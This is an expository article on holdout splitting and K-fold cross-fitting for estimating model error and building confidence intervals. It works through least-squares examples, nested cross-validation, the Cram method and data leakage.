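# Sample splitting and cross-fitting for measuring the error and uncertainty of learned models

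## Why a model's error is measured on data it was not trained on

Sample splitting and cross-fitting are two ways to use one dataset both to train a predictive model and to measure how well it predicts. In sample splitting, or holdout, the analyst trains the model on one part of the data and measures its error only on the rest. In cross-fitting, the analyst randomly divides the data into K equal parts, called folds, and trains K models, each on all the folds but one. Each model scores the observations in the fold it was not trained on, and the analyst pools the scores. Both methods are routine in statistics, econometrics and machine learning. The choice between them matters most when labelled data are scarce, because an observation held back to measure a model cannot also be used to train it.

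An observation is a set of features (inputs, such as a patient's age and weight) together with an outcome, the value to predict. A loss measures how far off a single prediction is. The usual loss for numerical outcomes is the squared loss, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. A model's error is its average loss over new observations from the same population, and its training loss is its average loss over the observations used to train it. The analyst can compute the training loss once the model is fitted, but wants to know the error.

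### Why the training loss is too low

Suppose two patients recover from an operation in 4 and 10 days, and a model predicts their average, 7 days, for every patient. It misses each of them by 3 days, so its mean squared error on the training data is 9. If we instead fit the model to one patient and predict the other, it misses by 6 days either way, and the mean squared error is 36.

The error of the 7-day prediction on a third patient should lie between the training loss of 9 and the held-out error of 36. If recovery times scatter around their true mean with variance σ², an average over n patients has an expected training loss of σ²(1 − 1/n) and an expected error on a new patient of σ²(1 + 1/n). With two patients, these are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ². The usual variance estimate from the values 4 and 10 is 18, which gives an estimated error of 27, three times the training loss. The 36 is too high because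 it measures predictions based on one patient, which are less accurate on average than predictions based on two.

The training loss comes out low because each patient's own outcome makes up half of the prediction for that patient. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, gives the general explanation: the noise in the training data influences the fitting, and then the evaluation as well. For squared loss the effect has an exact size. If the new cases have the same features as the training cases and only their outcomes are fresh, the expected gap between error and training loss, which the statistician Bradley Efron named optimism, is

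(2/n) × the sum over all n training observations of Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ),

where yᵢ is an observation's outcome and ŷᵢ the model's prediction for it. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, describe these covariances as "self-influence" terms: the more an outcome pulls its own prediction towards itself, the more flattering the training loss. New cases usually bring new features too. For least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the training squared loss, they proved that fresh features never lower the expected error and typically raise it.

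In the extreme case, a model is flexible enough to pass through every training point, so its training loss is zero however noisy the outcomes are. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that some such models predict new cases well and others predict them terribly. Since both kinds have a training loss of zero, that loss can't be used to distinguish them.

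*Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) states the inequality for any procedure that minimises a loss, not only least squares. The model with the lowest error in the class does not depend on the training sample, so on average its loss on that sample equals its error. The fitted model has a training loss at least as low, because it was chosen to minimise that loss, and an error at least as high, because no model in the class has a lower error than the best one. The fitted model's training loss is therefore no higher than its error on average, though chance can reverse the inequality in a single dataset.

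### Two roles for one observation

The oldest remedy is to hold out some data from training. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, describes a "cautious statistician" who sets aside a random part of the sample without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". No held-out outcome has influenced the model, so the average held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of that model's error. This guarantee no longer holds if the analyst adjusts the model after seeing the held-out result.

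Holdout uses each observation either for training or for testing. Cross-fitting uses each observation for both, which does no harm as long as no model is tested on its own training data. With 1,000 observations and K = 5, each fold holds 200. The first model trains on folds two to five and predicts the outcomes in fold one, the second trains on everything except fold two and predicts the outcomes there, and so on. Each observation is used to train four models and test the remaining one. The observation's loss under that remaining model is its out-of-fold loss. When the purpose is to estimate prediction error, the average of all 1,000 out-of-fold losses is the cross-validation estimate.

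Setting K equal to n leaves out one observation at a time, as in the second calculation with the two patients. Stone quotes Mosteller and Tukey's 1968 remark that doing so for every case "squeezes the data almost dry". Least squares needs only one fit for this, rather than n. In the shortcut that Rosset and Tibshirani give, the miss on observation i, for a model trained without it, equals its ordinary training miss divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the weight of the observation's own outcome in its prediction. Each patient above had a weight of one half, so a training miss of 3 days became 6. In a regression on d features these weights average exactly d/n, which suggests that the ratio of features to observations determines how misleading the training loss is.

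The K models in cross-fitting share most of their training data, and each observation influences the models that score other observations, so the out-of-fold losses are not independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, attribute considerable problems with confidence intervals to this dependence. Analysts also usually train a final model on all the data and use that instead of the K models, so no untouched observations are left to test it.

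Two lines of work led to these methods. In the first, Larson randomly divided a sample in a 1931 educational study to see how much a regression's apparent accuracy fell on cases not used to fit it. Leave-one-out followed in the 1960s, and Stone in 1974 and Geisser at about the same time made it a general method for choosing and assessing predictors. The second line came from theoretical statistics and aimed to estimate one number in a model that also contained an unknown function. *On Adaptive Estimation* (Bickel, 1982) estimates the function on a small initial part of the sample and averages it over the remainder. Forrester, Hooper and colleagues (2003), in *On the construction of efficient estimators in semiparametric models*, call this essentially an existence result and expect it to do poorly in samples of moderate size. *On Asymptotically Efficient Estimation in Semiparametric Models*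 (Schick, 1986) estimates the function on each half of the sample and averages it over the other, and needs weaker assumptions than Bickel. Lei traces the idea back further, to work by Hasminskii and Ibragimov in 1979. These methods were combined with machine learning later. According to *Robust causal inference with continuous instruments using the local instrumental variable curve* (2016), Robins and colleagues used splitting in 2008 without swapping the two samples, and Zheng and van der Laan introduced a general cross-fitted method in 2010. The name "cross-fitting" for swapping the two samples and averaging the results appears in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016).

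### What the user wants to know

Before choosing how to split the data, the analyst has to decide on the target, the exact quantity that an interval is meant to contain. People who ask how accurate the model is can mean quite different things.

A hospital about to install a model wants to know the model's error. That error is a fixed number, but it is unknown because nobody can test the model on the whole population. The natural way to report it is a confidence interval, a range computed from data that is meant to contain a fixed unknown quantity. An interval's coverage is how often it would contain its target if the whole study were repeated many times, so a 90% confidence interval with correct coverage would do so in nine studies out of ten. Bates and colleagues distinguish two possible targets, the error of the one model trained on the data at hand and the average error of models that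 the same procedure would produce on other datasets of the same size. Someone deploying a model cares about the first, while a researcher comparing two training procedures may care more about the second.

A doctor treating one patient wants a range for that patient's outcome, called a prediction interval. Its coverage is the chance that the outcome falls inside it. More data can narrow a confidence interval for a model's error almost to a point, but it cannot do this for a prediction interval because the patient's outcome is itself noisy. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reaches a chosen coverage level with any model, provided the analyst reserves some data to set the interval's width. The paper examines how much to reserve, since more training data improves the predictions and more reserved data makes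 the coverage more precise.

In other studies the model is only a tool for estimating a population average. In *Automated, efficient and model-free inference for randomized clinical trials* (2024), the analyst splits the trial's participants into K folds and, for each fold, trains models on the remaining folds to predict outcomes under both treatments. The analyst then uses the predictions to estimate the treatment's effect. Lei's example is the entropy of a distribution, which is the average negative logarithm of a density that the analyst must first estimate. Both methods produce a confidence interval for the average, and no one may ever check how accurate the model was.

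Training and evaluating on the same data can bias such an average even when the model is excellent. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an artificial predictor that lets a tiny share of each observation's own noise leak into its prediction. The share shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so the predictions become nearly perfect. Yet the bias in the estimated treatment effect grows without limit relative to the estimate's sampling error. In their simulation, two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same. A single half split would also have removed the bias, but *Semiparametrically Efficient Inference for Kernel Measures of Noise Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that evaluating on half the sample doubles the variance for large samples, and that cross-fitting recovers the lost precision.

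### A running example

An analyst has n = 1,000 observations, each with d features drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise with variance 1. The analyst estimates the unknown weights by least squares. No model can predict the noise, so even a perfect one has an error of 1. A fitted model's excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds 1.

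After training on m observations, with m larger than d + 1, the expected training loss is 1 − d/m and the expected error is

R(m) = 1 + d/(m − d − 1).

Patil and colleagues give both quantities, and Rosset and Tibshirani prove the equivalent result in a few lines. The training features form a table X with m rows and d columns. The estimated weights equal the true ones plus a random deviation with covariance matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹. A new case has independent features of variance 1, so the deviation increases its expected squared loss by the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. For normally distributed features, the matrix averages to the identity matrix divided by m − d − 1, so its d diagonal entries sum to d/(m − d − 1) on average.

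If the training features were perfectly uncorrelated and of equal size, the excess would be only d/m. Chance correlations among them make some combinations of weights hard to estimate, and the excess grows quickly as d approaches m. With 498 features and 500 training observations, the expected training loss is 0.004 and the expected error is 499.

With such a formula, an analyst can correct the training loss instead of holding out data, which is a reasonable option for least squares. Rosset and Tibshirani tested several corrections in simulations with 100 observations. One that took the noise variance as known did very well when the true relationship was linear and very poorly when it was not. Another, which estimated the noise variance from the data, was competitive with leave-one-out cross-validation in nearly every setting. However, the formulas are specific to least squares, whereas cross-validation,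 as Lei observes, needs only an estimator and a loss function. Their accuracy also depends on how the features are distributed. For normal features, the expected error does not depend on the true weights or on correlations among the features. In the simulations, the formula for expected error was also accurate for evenly spread features, but the real error was well above the predicted value when features were heavy-tailed.

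For the running example the formula is exact, and it gives the following expected values.

| Observations used for training (m) | Training loss, d = 50 | Error R(m), d = 50 | Training loss, d = 200 | Error R(m), d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.900 | 1.111 | 0.600 | 1.669 |
| 900 | 0.944 | 1.059 | 0.778 | 1.286 |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 1.053 | 0.800 | 1.250 |

The three rows show training on half the data, on the nine tenths that each model gets in ten-fold cross-fitting, and on all of it. With 50 features, training on half the data raises the error from 1.053 to 1.111, an increase of less than 6 percent that many analysts would accept in order to measure the error on held-out data. With 200 features, the error rises by a third, from 1.250 to 1.669. Ten-fold cross-fitting stays within 3 percent of the full-data error in both cases.

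If the model trained on 500 observations goes into use, its error is 1.669. If the analyst instead retrains on all 1,000 after the measurement, the error falls to about 1.250, and the held-out figure overstates it by 0.42. In this formula, halving the training data always more than doubles the excess error, so a half split adds little error only when the excess is already small on the full data.

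## Holding out half the data

In the running example with 50 features, a half split makes the model only slightly worse. In exchange, the analyst gets 500 observations that played no part in training, and can turn them into a confidence interval without knowing how the model works:

1. Shuffle the observations and set t of them aside (here t = 500).
2. Train the model on the other m = n − t.
3. Compute the fitted model's loss on each held-out observation.
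4. Average the t losses. This average, L, is the estimate of the model's error.
5. Compute the standard deviation s of the t losses and divide it by √t. The result is the standard error, the typical distance between L and the model's true error.
6. Report L ± 1.96 × s/√t as the 95% confidence interval. For a 90% interval, use 1.64 in place of 1.96.

For a classifier whose loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval can replace the normal approximation in step 6. The number of mistakes k among t held-out cases follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in t tosses of a biased coin. The interval's lower limit is the error rate at which k or more mistakes would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability. With 50 mistakes in 500 cases, the exact interval runs from 7.5 to 13.0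 percent, close to the normal interval of 7.4 to 12.6 percent. With no mistakes in 500 cases, the normal interval contains only zero, while the exact interval runs from 0 to 0.7 percent.

The exact interval matters most for small test sets. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct an example with 120 observations, 18 of them (15 percent) in the test set. Over 20 random splits, the accuracy ranges from 77.8 to 94.4 percent. The highest accuracy corresponds to 17 correct out of 18, for which the exact interval for the error rate runs from 0.1 to 27 percent.

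### Why the interval is valid for any learner

Once training is over and the fitted model is fixed, the only randomness in each held-out loss comes from its own observation. The observations are independent draws from the population and training used none of the held-out ones, so the held-out losses are independent too. Each has an expected value equal to the model's error. L is the average of these t losses, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal when t is large. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) call this a trivial application of the theorem in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*.

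The argument doesn't depend on the learner, so it works for least squares, a neural network or a procedure whose workings are unknown. It also holds for each training set separately, so the target is the error of the specific model the analyst trained. Cross-fitting is harder to analyze because its out-of-fold losses are not independent.

The argument requires new cases to come from the same population as the held-out ones, losses with finite variance, and a large enough t. Bates and colleagues tested small values of t by repeatedly drawing small samples from a dataset of US communities, training on 80 percent of each sample to predict crime rates, and computing 90% intervals from the rest. The intervals should have missed their target 10 percent of the time, but they missed it 34 percent of the time with 10 held-out communities and 25 percent with 20. Nearly all the misses were too low,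 probably because most squared losses are small and a few are very large. A test set of 10 often contains none of the large ones, which makes both L and s too small. The target was the error of a model refitted on the whole sample, but refitting usually lowers the error, which would tend to make the intervals too high.

### Width against model quality

In the running example, the difference between a new outcome and the fitted model's prediction is normally distributed with mean zero and variance equal to the model's error R. The squared difference therefore has standard deviation √2 × R. For R = 1.111 this is 1.57, so the standard error is 1.57/√500 = 0.070 and the 95% interval is about 1.111 ± 0.138, or 0.97 to 1.25. The half-width is larger than the model's excess error of 0.111, so even with 500 test cases the analyst cannot tell this model from a perfect one, whose error would be 1.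 Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 3,800 held-out observations.

The same formula, 1.96 × R × √(2/t), gives the trade-off for other splits of the 1,000 observations.

| Held-out share | Error R, d = 50 | 95% half-width, d = 50 | Error R, d = 200 | 95% half-width, d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.059 | 0.294 | 1.286 | 0.356 |
| 20% | 1.067 | 0.209 | 1.334 | 0.261 |
| 30% | 1.077 | 0.172 | 1.401 | 0.224 |
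| 40% | 1.091 | 0.151 | 1.501 | 0.208 |
| 50% | 1.111 | 0.138 | 1.669 | 0.207 |

With 50 features, holding out half the data instead of a tenth more than halves the width of the interval and raises the error by 5 percent. With 200 features, increasing the held-out share from 40 to 50 percent raises the error by 11 percent and barely narrows the interval. The model is worse and its losses vary more, which makes their average less precise and offsets the benefit of the extra test cases.

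An equal split is therefore a convention, and it suits some tasks badly. Das and colleagues find that it is not generally optimal for prediction intervals. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) puts the best test share in cross-validation mostly between 5% and 25% of the data, depending on the model and the noise. In *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting*, Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2026) compare ways of analysing online experiments at Amazon by applying each method to one part of an experiment's data and checking it against the other part. They also find that equal parts need not give the best balance of bias and variance.

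Repeating the random split many times and averaging the results reduces the effect of chance in any one split. But every repetition reuses the same data, so the repetitions are not independent. Computing a standard error as if they were independent would give a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Deploying the tested model or refitting

After the test, the analyst can deploy the model trained on 500 observations, whose error the interval is meant to contain, or train a new model on all 1,000 and deploy that. The second option is common, but, as Baygin and colleagues point out, nobody has independently assessed the refitted model unless another untouched test set exists.

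Bates and colleagues worked out what the held-out estimate is worth in that case, for least squares with normal noise. On average, the squared standard error from step 5 equals

Suppose a model is trained on m = n/2 independent observations, and L is its average loss on the other half. The mean squared distance between L and the average error of models trained on all n observations is the sum of three terms. The first is the variance of the half-trained model's error across training sets. The second is the squared gap between the average errors at m and at n. The third is the variance of L given the trained model, averaged over training sets, which arises because the held-out half is finite.

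Neither subtracted term can be negative, so the standard error is too small for the new target. In the running example with 50 features, the equation is 0.0049 = 0.0089 − 0.0006 − 0.0034. The typical distance between L and the new target is the square root of 0.0089, about 0.095, but the analyst reports a standard error of 0.070. Most of the shortfall comes from pessimism, since L centres on 1.111 and the refitted model's average error is 1.053. Without that gap, the correct standard error would be 0.074. The analyst's 95% interval contains the average error of refitted models in a little under 90 percent of datasets, and when it misses, it usually lies above the true value.

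Based on their simulations, Bates and colleagues judge the effect too small to be a major worry in practice. That is reasonable with 50 features, but not for a half split with 200. There the interval is about 1.669 ± 0.207, which nearly always lies entirely above the refitted model's error of about 1.250. The held-out estimate can also be much too high when data are very scarce. In one of their simulations, with 50 observations, 500 features and an 80/20 split, it averaged 3.08, while the refitted models had an average error of 2.37. With 100 observations, the averages were 1.63 and 1.54.

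In a linear model with normal noise, L carries no information about whether the particular refitted model is better or worse than average. Adding the same linear function of the features to every outcome shifts the least-squares coefficients but leaves each held-out miss unchanged. L therefore depends on the outcomes only through the residuals of the full-data regression, which are its misses on its own training data. The refitted model's error depends only on its coefficients, which are independent of the residuals given the features.

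In the running example little is lost, because the error of a model trained on 1,000 observations varies by only about 0.01 between training sets. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues say that the difference is negligible for learners whose error approaches its limit faster than 1/√n, but can be substantial for flexible learners such as random forests with many features.

When a model's excess error is small, refitting it on all the data gives a better model, and the error measured on the held-out half overstates the new model's error. Someone who must vouch for the exact model in use should deploy the one that was tested.

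### Evaluating the final rule in batches

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, propose a way to train on all the data and still evaluate the final result. They apply it to treatment rules, which decide from a patient's characteristics whether to treat. A rule's value is the average outcome if everyone received the treatment it prescribes. The analyst randomly divides the data into batches, for instance 20 batches of 50 observations, and picks a baseline rule such as treating nobody. The method then proceeds as follows:

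1. Learn rule 1 from batch 1. Use batches 2 to 20 to estimate how much better it is than the baseline.
2. Learn rule 2 from batches 1 and 2. Use batches 3 to 20 to estimate how much better it is than rule 1.
3. Continue in this way up to rule 19, whose gain over rule 18 is estimated on batch 20 alone.
4. Learn rule 20 from all the data, and add up the 19 estimated gains.

The advantage of rule 20 over the baseline is the sum of 20 successive gains, and all but the last can be estimated on observations that neither rule in the comparison was trained on. The early changes to the rule are large, and up to 950 observations are available to evaluate them. Less data remains for the later changes, but they are small and need less. To estimate a gain, the analyst weights each patient's outcome by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that patient received, then multiplies it by the change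 in the rule for that patient. Patients for whom successive rules agree therefore add no noise. An ordinary holdout is the special case with two batches.

The resulting normal interval is valid for large samples if the average change in the rule after j batches shrinks faster than 1/j. This condition is demanding. Even a simple average narrowly fails it, because adding one more batch of fixed size moves the average by an amount of order 1/j. Jia and colleagues say that many common learners appear to satisfy the condition in practice. For the others, they blend each new rule with the previous one, giving the new rule less and less weight. They advise leaving the learner unmodified for at least the first 80 percent of the data. Imai (2024), in slides also titled *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, recommends using batches of about 5 percent of the data and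 plotting the estimated gains to check that they shrink toward zero.

The simulations used 77 artificial settings from a 2016 data competition, with 3,000 simulated datasets for each. Compared with an 80/20 split, the Cram method reduced the standard error of the evaluation by more than 40 percent, about as much as tripling the test set. The learned rules were also better because they were trained on all the data. The estimates had a small negative bias at 1,000 observations because the rule was still changing at the last step. The bias disappeared when the target was rule 19 instead of rule 20. The advantage over splitting was smaller for neural networks and forests than for linear regression.

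Jia and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of oestrogen in 502 men with advanced prostate cancer, in which the average gain in survival was 1.1 months and not statistically significant. The Cram method estimated that its learned rule would add 7.77 months compared with giving everyone the placebo, with a 90% interval from 0.50 to 15.04. The 80/20 split gave 3.90 months, with an interval from −7.03 to 14.84. The intervals are the more informative comparison. Cram's is narrower, although it would also include zero at the 95% level. The gap between 7.77 and 3.90 does not measure the accuracy of either estimate, because the two rules differ.

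### Leakage

All these guarantees fail if information from the held-out observations reaches the training process (leakage). According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leakage.

A common mistake is to use the held-out data for decisions, which makes the error estimate too low. An analyst may compare several models on these data and keep the best, or use them for early stopping, which halts a neural network's training when the loss on some set of observations stops improving. Suppose 20 models in the running example were equally good, each with a standard error of 0.070. If their measurement errors were independent, the lowest of the 20 estimates would be about 0.13 too low on average, nearly the full half-width of the interval. Models scored on the same observations have correlated errors, so the real bias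 is smaller but still downward. A three-way split avoids this bias by using one part to train the models, one to guide the choices and one to measure the final model once. To detect the problem, the analyst can look for code that scores the same test data more than once. LeakageDetector 2.0 (2025) automates this search in notebooks. The definitive check is to score the chosen model on new observations.

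Preprocessing before the split can also cause leakage. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured how much different mistakes inflate a classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The study compared results with and without each mistake on the same train/test splits, using eight datasets and three kinds of model.

| Mistake | Average change in AUC, percentage points |
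|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, computed on all the data | +2.42 |
| Selecting features using all the data | +1.93 |
| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training set | +1.52 |
| Rescaling features using all the data | −0.01 |
| Filling in missing values using all the data | −0.11 |

Mistakes matter only when they expose the training process to held-out outcomes. In the first row, the average that replaces a test case's category includes that case's own outcome. In a separate experiment with logistic regression, this inflated the AUC by 5.87 points with about two observations per category and by 0.61 with fifty. The effect also depends on the learner. Copied test cases raised the AUC of random forests by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by 0.65.

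Leakage can do far more harm when there is little real signal. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 60 cases have random labels, so no classifier can beat 50 percent on new cases. Selecting features on all the data first gives an accuracy of 93.3 percent, while selecting them within the training data gives 51.7 percent. Analysts can test for leakage in a similar way, by shuffling the outcomes so that no real relationship remains and rerunning the whole pipeline, including preprocessing and tuning. If performance is clearly better than chance, held-out outcomes are reaching the model. LeakageDetector 2.0 instead checks the code for preprocessing steps that come before the data is split.

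The last way information can leak between the halves is for one person's records to appear on both sides of the split. Baygin and colleagues consider 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. A model can learn to recognise a person from some segments and recall that person's diagnosis for the rest, which doesn't help with a new patient. The analyst should assign all of a person's records to one side and check that no identifier or duplicate record appears on both. If a split by record gives a much better score than a split by person, the model is probably recognising individuals. Shuffling the outcomes can also reveal this, if all of one person's records receive the same shuffled outcome.

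Splitting by person still leaves several records of each person in the test set, and the losses on those records are not independent. If a held-out half contains 15 people with 20 segments each, and losses within a person have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in step 5 is too small by a factor of about 3.2. The analyst should average the losses within each person, then compute the standard error from the 15 averages.

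Cross-fitting does not protect against any of this. *bioLeak* (2026) warns that normalising data or selecting features before forming the folds biases cross-validation in the same way. If one person's records fall in different folds, the model can recognise that person, and a cross-validation score used to choose a model is too optimistic as an estimate of that model's error. Repeating the procedure with new random folds makes the estimate more stable but does not remove the bias.

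## K-fold cross-fitting for error estimates

In the running example, a half split estimates error from only 500 of the 1,000 observations, while cross-validation uses all 1,000. With ten folds, each model trains on 900 observations and is scored on the other 100. Every step that uses outcomes, such as feature selection and tuning, should use only those 900. The usual confidence interval treats the n out-of-fold losses like the losses on a held-out half. Their standard deviation s divided by √n is the simple standard error, and the 95% interval is the cross-validation estimate ± 1.96 × s/√n.

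With 50 features, a model trained on 900 observations has an expected error of 1.059, and its losses have a standard deviation of √2 × 1.059 = 1.50. The simple standard error is 1.50/√1000 = 0.047, so the interval is about ±0.093, a third narrower than the half split's ±0.138.

Most of that gain comes from the larger number of test points. Testing on 1,000 observations instead of 500 divides the half-width by √2, from 0.138 to 0.097. Training on 900 observations instead of 500 lowers the error and the spread of the losses, which reduces the half-width further to 0.093. With 200 features, the extra test points reduce the half-width from 0.207 to 0.146, and the better models reduce it to 0.113, so better training accounts for more than a third of the gain.

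### What cross-validation estimates

As with a single split, the target could be the error of the final model, trained on all 1,000 observations, or the average error over training sets. With cross-validation, it could also be the average error of the K models that produced the losses. Cross-validation is least informative about the final model's error, which is usually the one users want.

Bates and colleagues proved that, for least squares with normal noise, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the final model's error given the features. The reason is the same as for a model refitted after a half split. Suppose two laboratories study 1,000 patients each, with identical features but independent noise in the outcomes. Cross-validation on the second laboratory's data would be exactly as informative about the error of the first laboratory's model as cross-validation on the first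 laboratory's own data.

The estimate still tracks the average error over training sets, which is nearly the same for both laboratories. How much it matters to confuse the two targets depends on how much the final model's error varies around that average. In the running example, the standard deviation of the final model's error is about 0.011 with 50 features and 0.028 with 200, while the simple standard errors are 0.047 and 0.058. An interval for the final model's error should therefore be slightly wider than one for the average, and the difference matters more as features are added.

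The independence result is specific to least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the final model's error. They also found that the two are weakly correlated when the learner uses regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

### The covariances behind the simple standard error

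The simple standard error ignores the dependence among the out-of-fold losses. Three numbers describe that dependence: the variance a₁ of a single loss, the covariance a₂ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance a₃ of two losses in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is

a₁/n + a₂ × (n/K − 1)/n + a₃ × (n − n/K)/n.

The simple standard error includes only the first term and omits the covariances. Even tiny covariances can matter, because each loss can covary with 999 others.

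The size of the effect can be calculated for least squares with leave-one-out. The weight hᵢ in the leave-one-out shortcut is close to d/n for every observation, so the estimate is close to the residual sum of squares divided by n(1 − d/n)². Its variance is about 2/[n(1 − d/n)³], while the simple formula gives 2/[n(1 − d/n)²]. The simple standard error is therefore about √(1 − d/n) times the correct one, which makes it about 3 percent too small with 50 features and 11 percent too small with 200. When the final model's own variation is also included, the nominal 95% interval contains that model's error in about 94 percent of datasets with 50 features and 89 percent with 200.

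An analyst can make this correction for least squares because the theory supplies the covariances. For other learners, the covariances are hard to estimate from the losses. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution. Suppose chance features of one dataset raise all 1,000 losses by the same amount. The average rises by that amount, but the differences among the losses stay the same, so the analyst cannot tell from a single run whether the increase is due to chance or the learner's error really is higher.

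The theorem does not make valid intervals impossible. It means that an analyst needs either more model fits or an assumption about the learner.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues take the first route. Their method, nested cross-validation, measures how far a cross-validation estimate typically lies from the truth by running cross-validation on part of the data and comparing its answer with fresh observations. With n = 1,000 and K = 10, one round works like this:

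1. Set aside one fold of 100 observations.
2. Run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 900 and call the result A.
3. Train one model on all 900 and call its average loss on the 100 reserved observations B.
4. Record the squared difference (A − B)², and the variance of the 100 reserved losses divided by 100.
5. Repeat for each of the ten folds, and then for many new random divisions into folds.

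The gap between A and B has two parts: the error of the cross-validation estimate, and the noise in B from having only 100 test cases. B is an unbiased measurement of the model trained on the 900, and nothing in the reserved fold influenced A, so the two parts are uncorrelated. Hence

mean of (A − true error)² = mean of (A − B)² − mean of (B − true error)².

Step 4 estimates each term on the right. The square root of the difference, rescaled slightly from 900 observations to 1,000, replaces the simple standard error. It is restricted to lie between the simple standard error and √K times that value, the upper limit being what would apply if only one fold's worth of losses carried information. The resulting interval is for the error of the final model, and the same computations give a correction for training on fewer than n observations.

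Bates and colleagues compared the simple and nested intervals in settings with few observations or many features. They aimed for 90% coverage, so correct intervals would miss the final model's error 10% of the time.

| Setting | Simple interval misses | Nested interval misses | Nested width ÷ simple width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features, n = 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 1,000 features, n = 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
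| Sparse logistic regression, 1,000 features, n = 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse linear regression, 500 features, n = 50 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Sparse linear regression, 500 features, n = 100 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates in US communities, 99 features, n = 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates in US communities, 99 features, n = 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |

The simple intervals missed about twice as often as they should have. The nested intervals missed at close to the target rate, though they were still too narrow in three of the four smallest samples. In all the simulations, the nested intervals were narrower than those from an 80/20 split, which were more than twice as wide as the simple ones.

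These are hard cases, and the simple interval improves with more data. In least squares with 20 features, Bates and colleagues found that coverage was poor until n reached about 400. But when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations, the simple interval stays too narrow at any sample size. Even on ordinary tabular data, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that nominal 95% intervals from K-fold standard errors had only about 55% coverage across 1,833 datasets.

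Nested cross-validation with 200 random divisions, as Bates and colleagues ran it, took about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. For a logistic regression on 100 observations, the run time rose from 0.02 seconds to about 12, which is manageable, but a similar increase would rule the method out for a learner that takes an hour to train. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this problem for one family of models. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), a study of how well survey data predict people's life outcomes, uses the simple standard error instead. The paper gives computing time as one reason and adds that its main claims do not depend on the exact coverage. It interprets the standard error as variation across datasets of the same size, which matches what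 cross-validation estimates best.

### An exact identity for the variance

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, trace the dependence described by the covariances a₂ and a₃ to individual observations. Each observation affects the estimate through its own loss when it is tested and through the models it helps train.

An observation's testing influence is its average loss over models trained on random sets of m other observations. Its training influence is m times the change in a model's expected error when the observation replaces a random one in the training set.

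The simplest learner makes both concrete. Suppose the model predicts the training average for everyone, and the outcomes have mean μ and variance σ². An observation with outcome y has

- testing influence (y − μ)² + σ²/m,
- training influence [(y − μ)² − σ²]/m.

With m = 900, an observation two standard deviations from the mean has a testing influence of about 4σ² and a training influence of about 0.003σ².

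How much each influence counts depends on the splits. Let vᵢ be the share of all the tests that fall on observation i, and wᵢ its share of all the training use. Each set of shares sums to 1. Write V for the variance of the testing influence across observations, T for the variance of the training influence, and C for their covariance. For any scheme in which every training set has the same size, the variance of the estimate for a given set of splits is exactly

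V × Σvᵢ² + T × Σwᵢ² + 2C × Σvᵢwᵢ + joint terms.

The joint terms capture the effects that two or more observations have together beyond the sum of their separate effects. They never reduce the variance. For many learners they shrink faster than 1/n, leaving the first-order variance. The identity separates the properties of the learner, the loss and the population (V, T and C) from those of the splitting scheme (the shares), so we can compare schemes without knowing the learner.

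**K-fold versus repeated random splits.** In K-fold cross-validation, every observation is tested once and trains K − 1 models, so all the shares equal 1/n and the first-order variance is (V + T + 2C)/n. Unequal shares can only raise this variance, so no other scheme with the same training size has a lower one. Ten independent random 90/10 splits also take ten model fits, but they leave about 35 percent of the observations untested, while others are tested two or three times. If T and C are negligible, the variance is 1.9 times that of ten-fold cross-validation. In the running example, this would widen the half-width from ±0.093 to about ±0.128. Reducing the excess variance to 10 percent would take 90 random splits.

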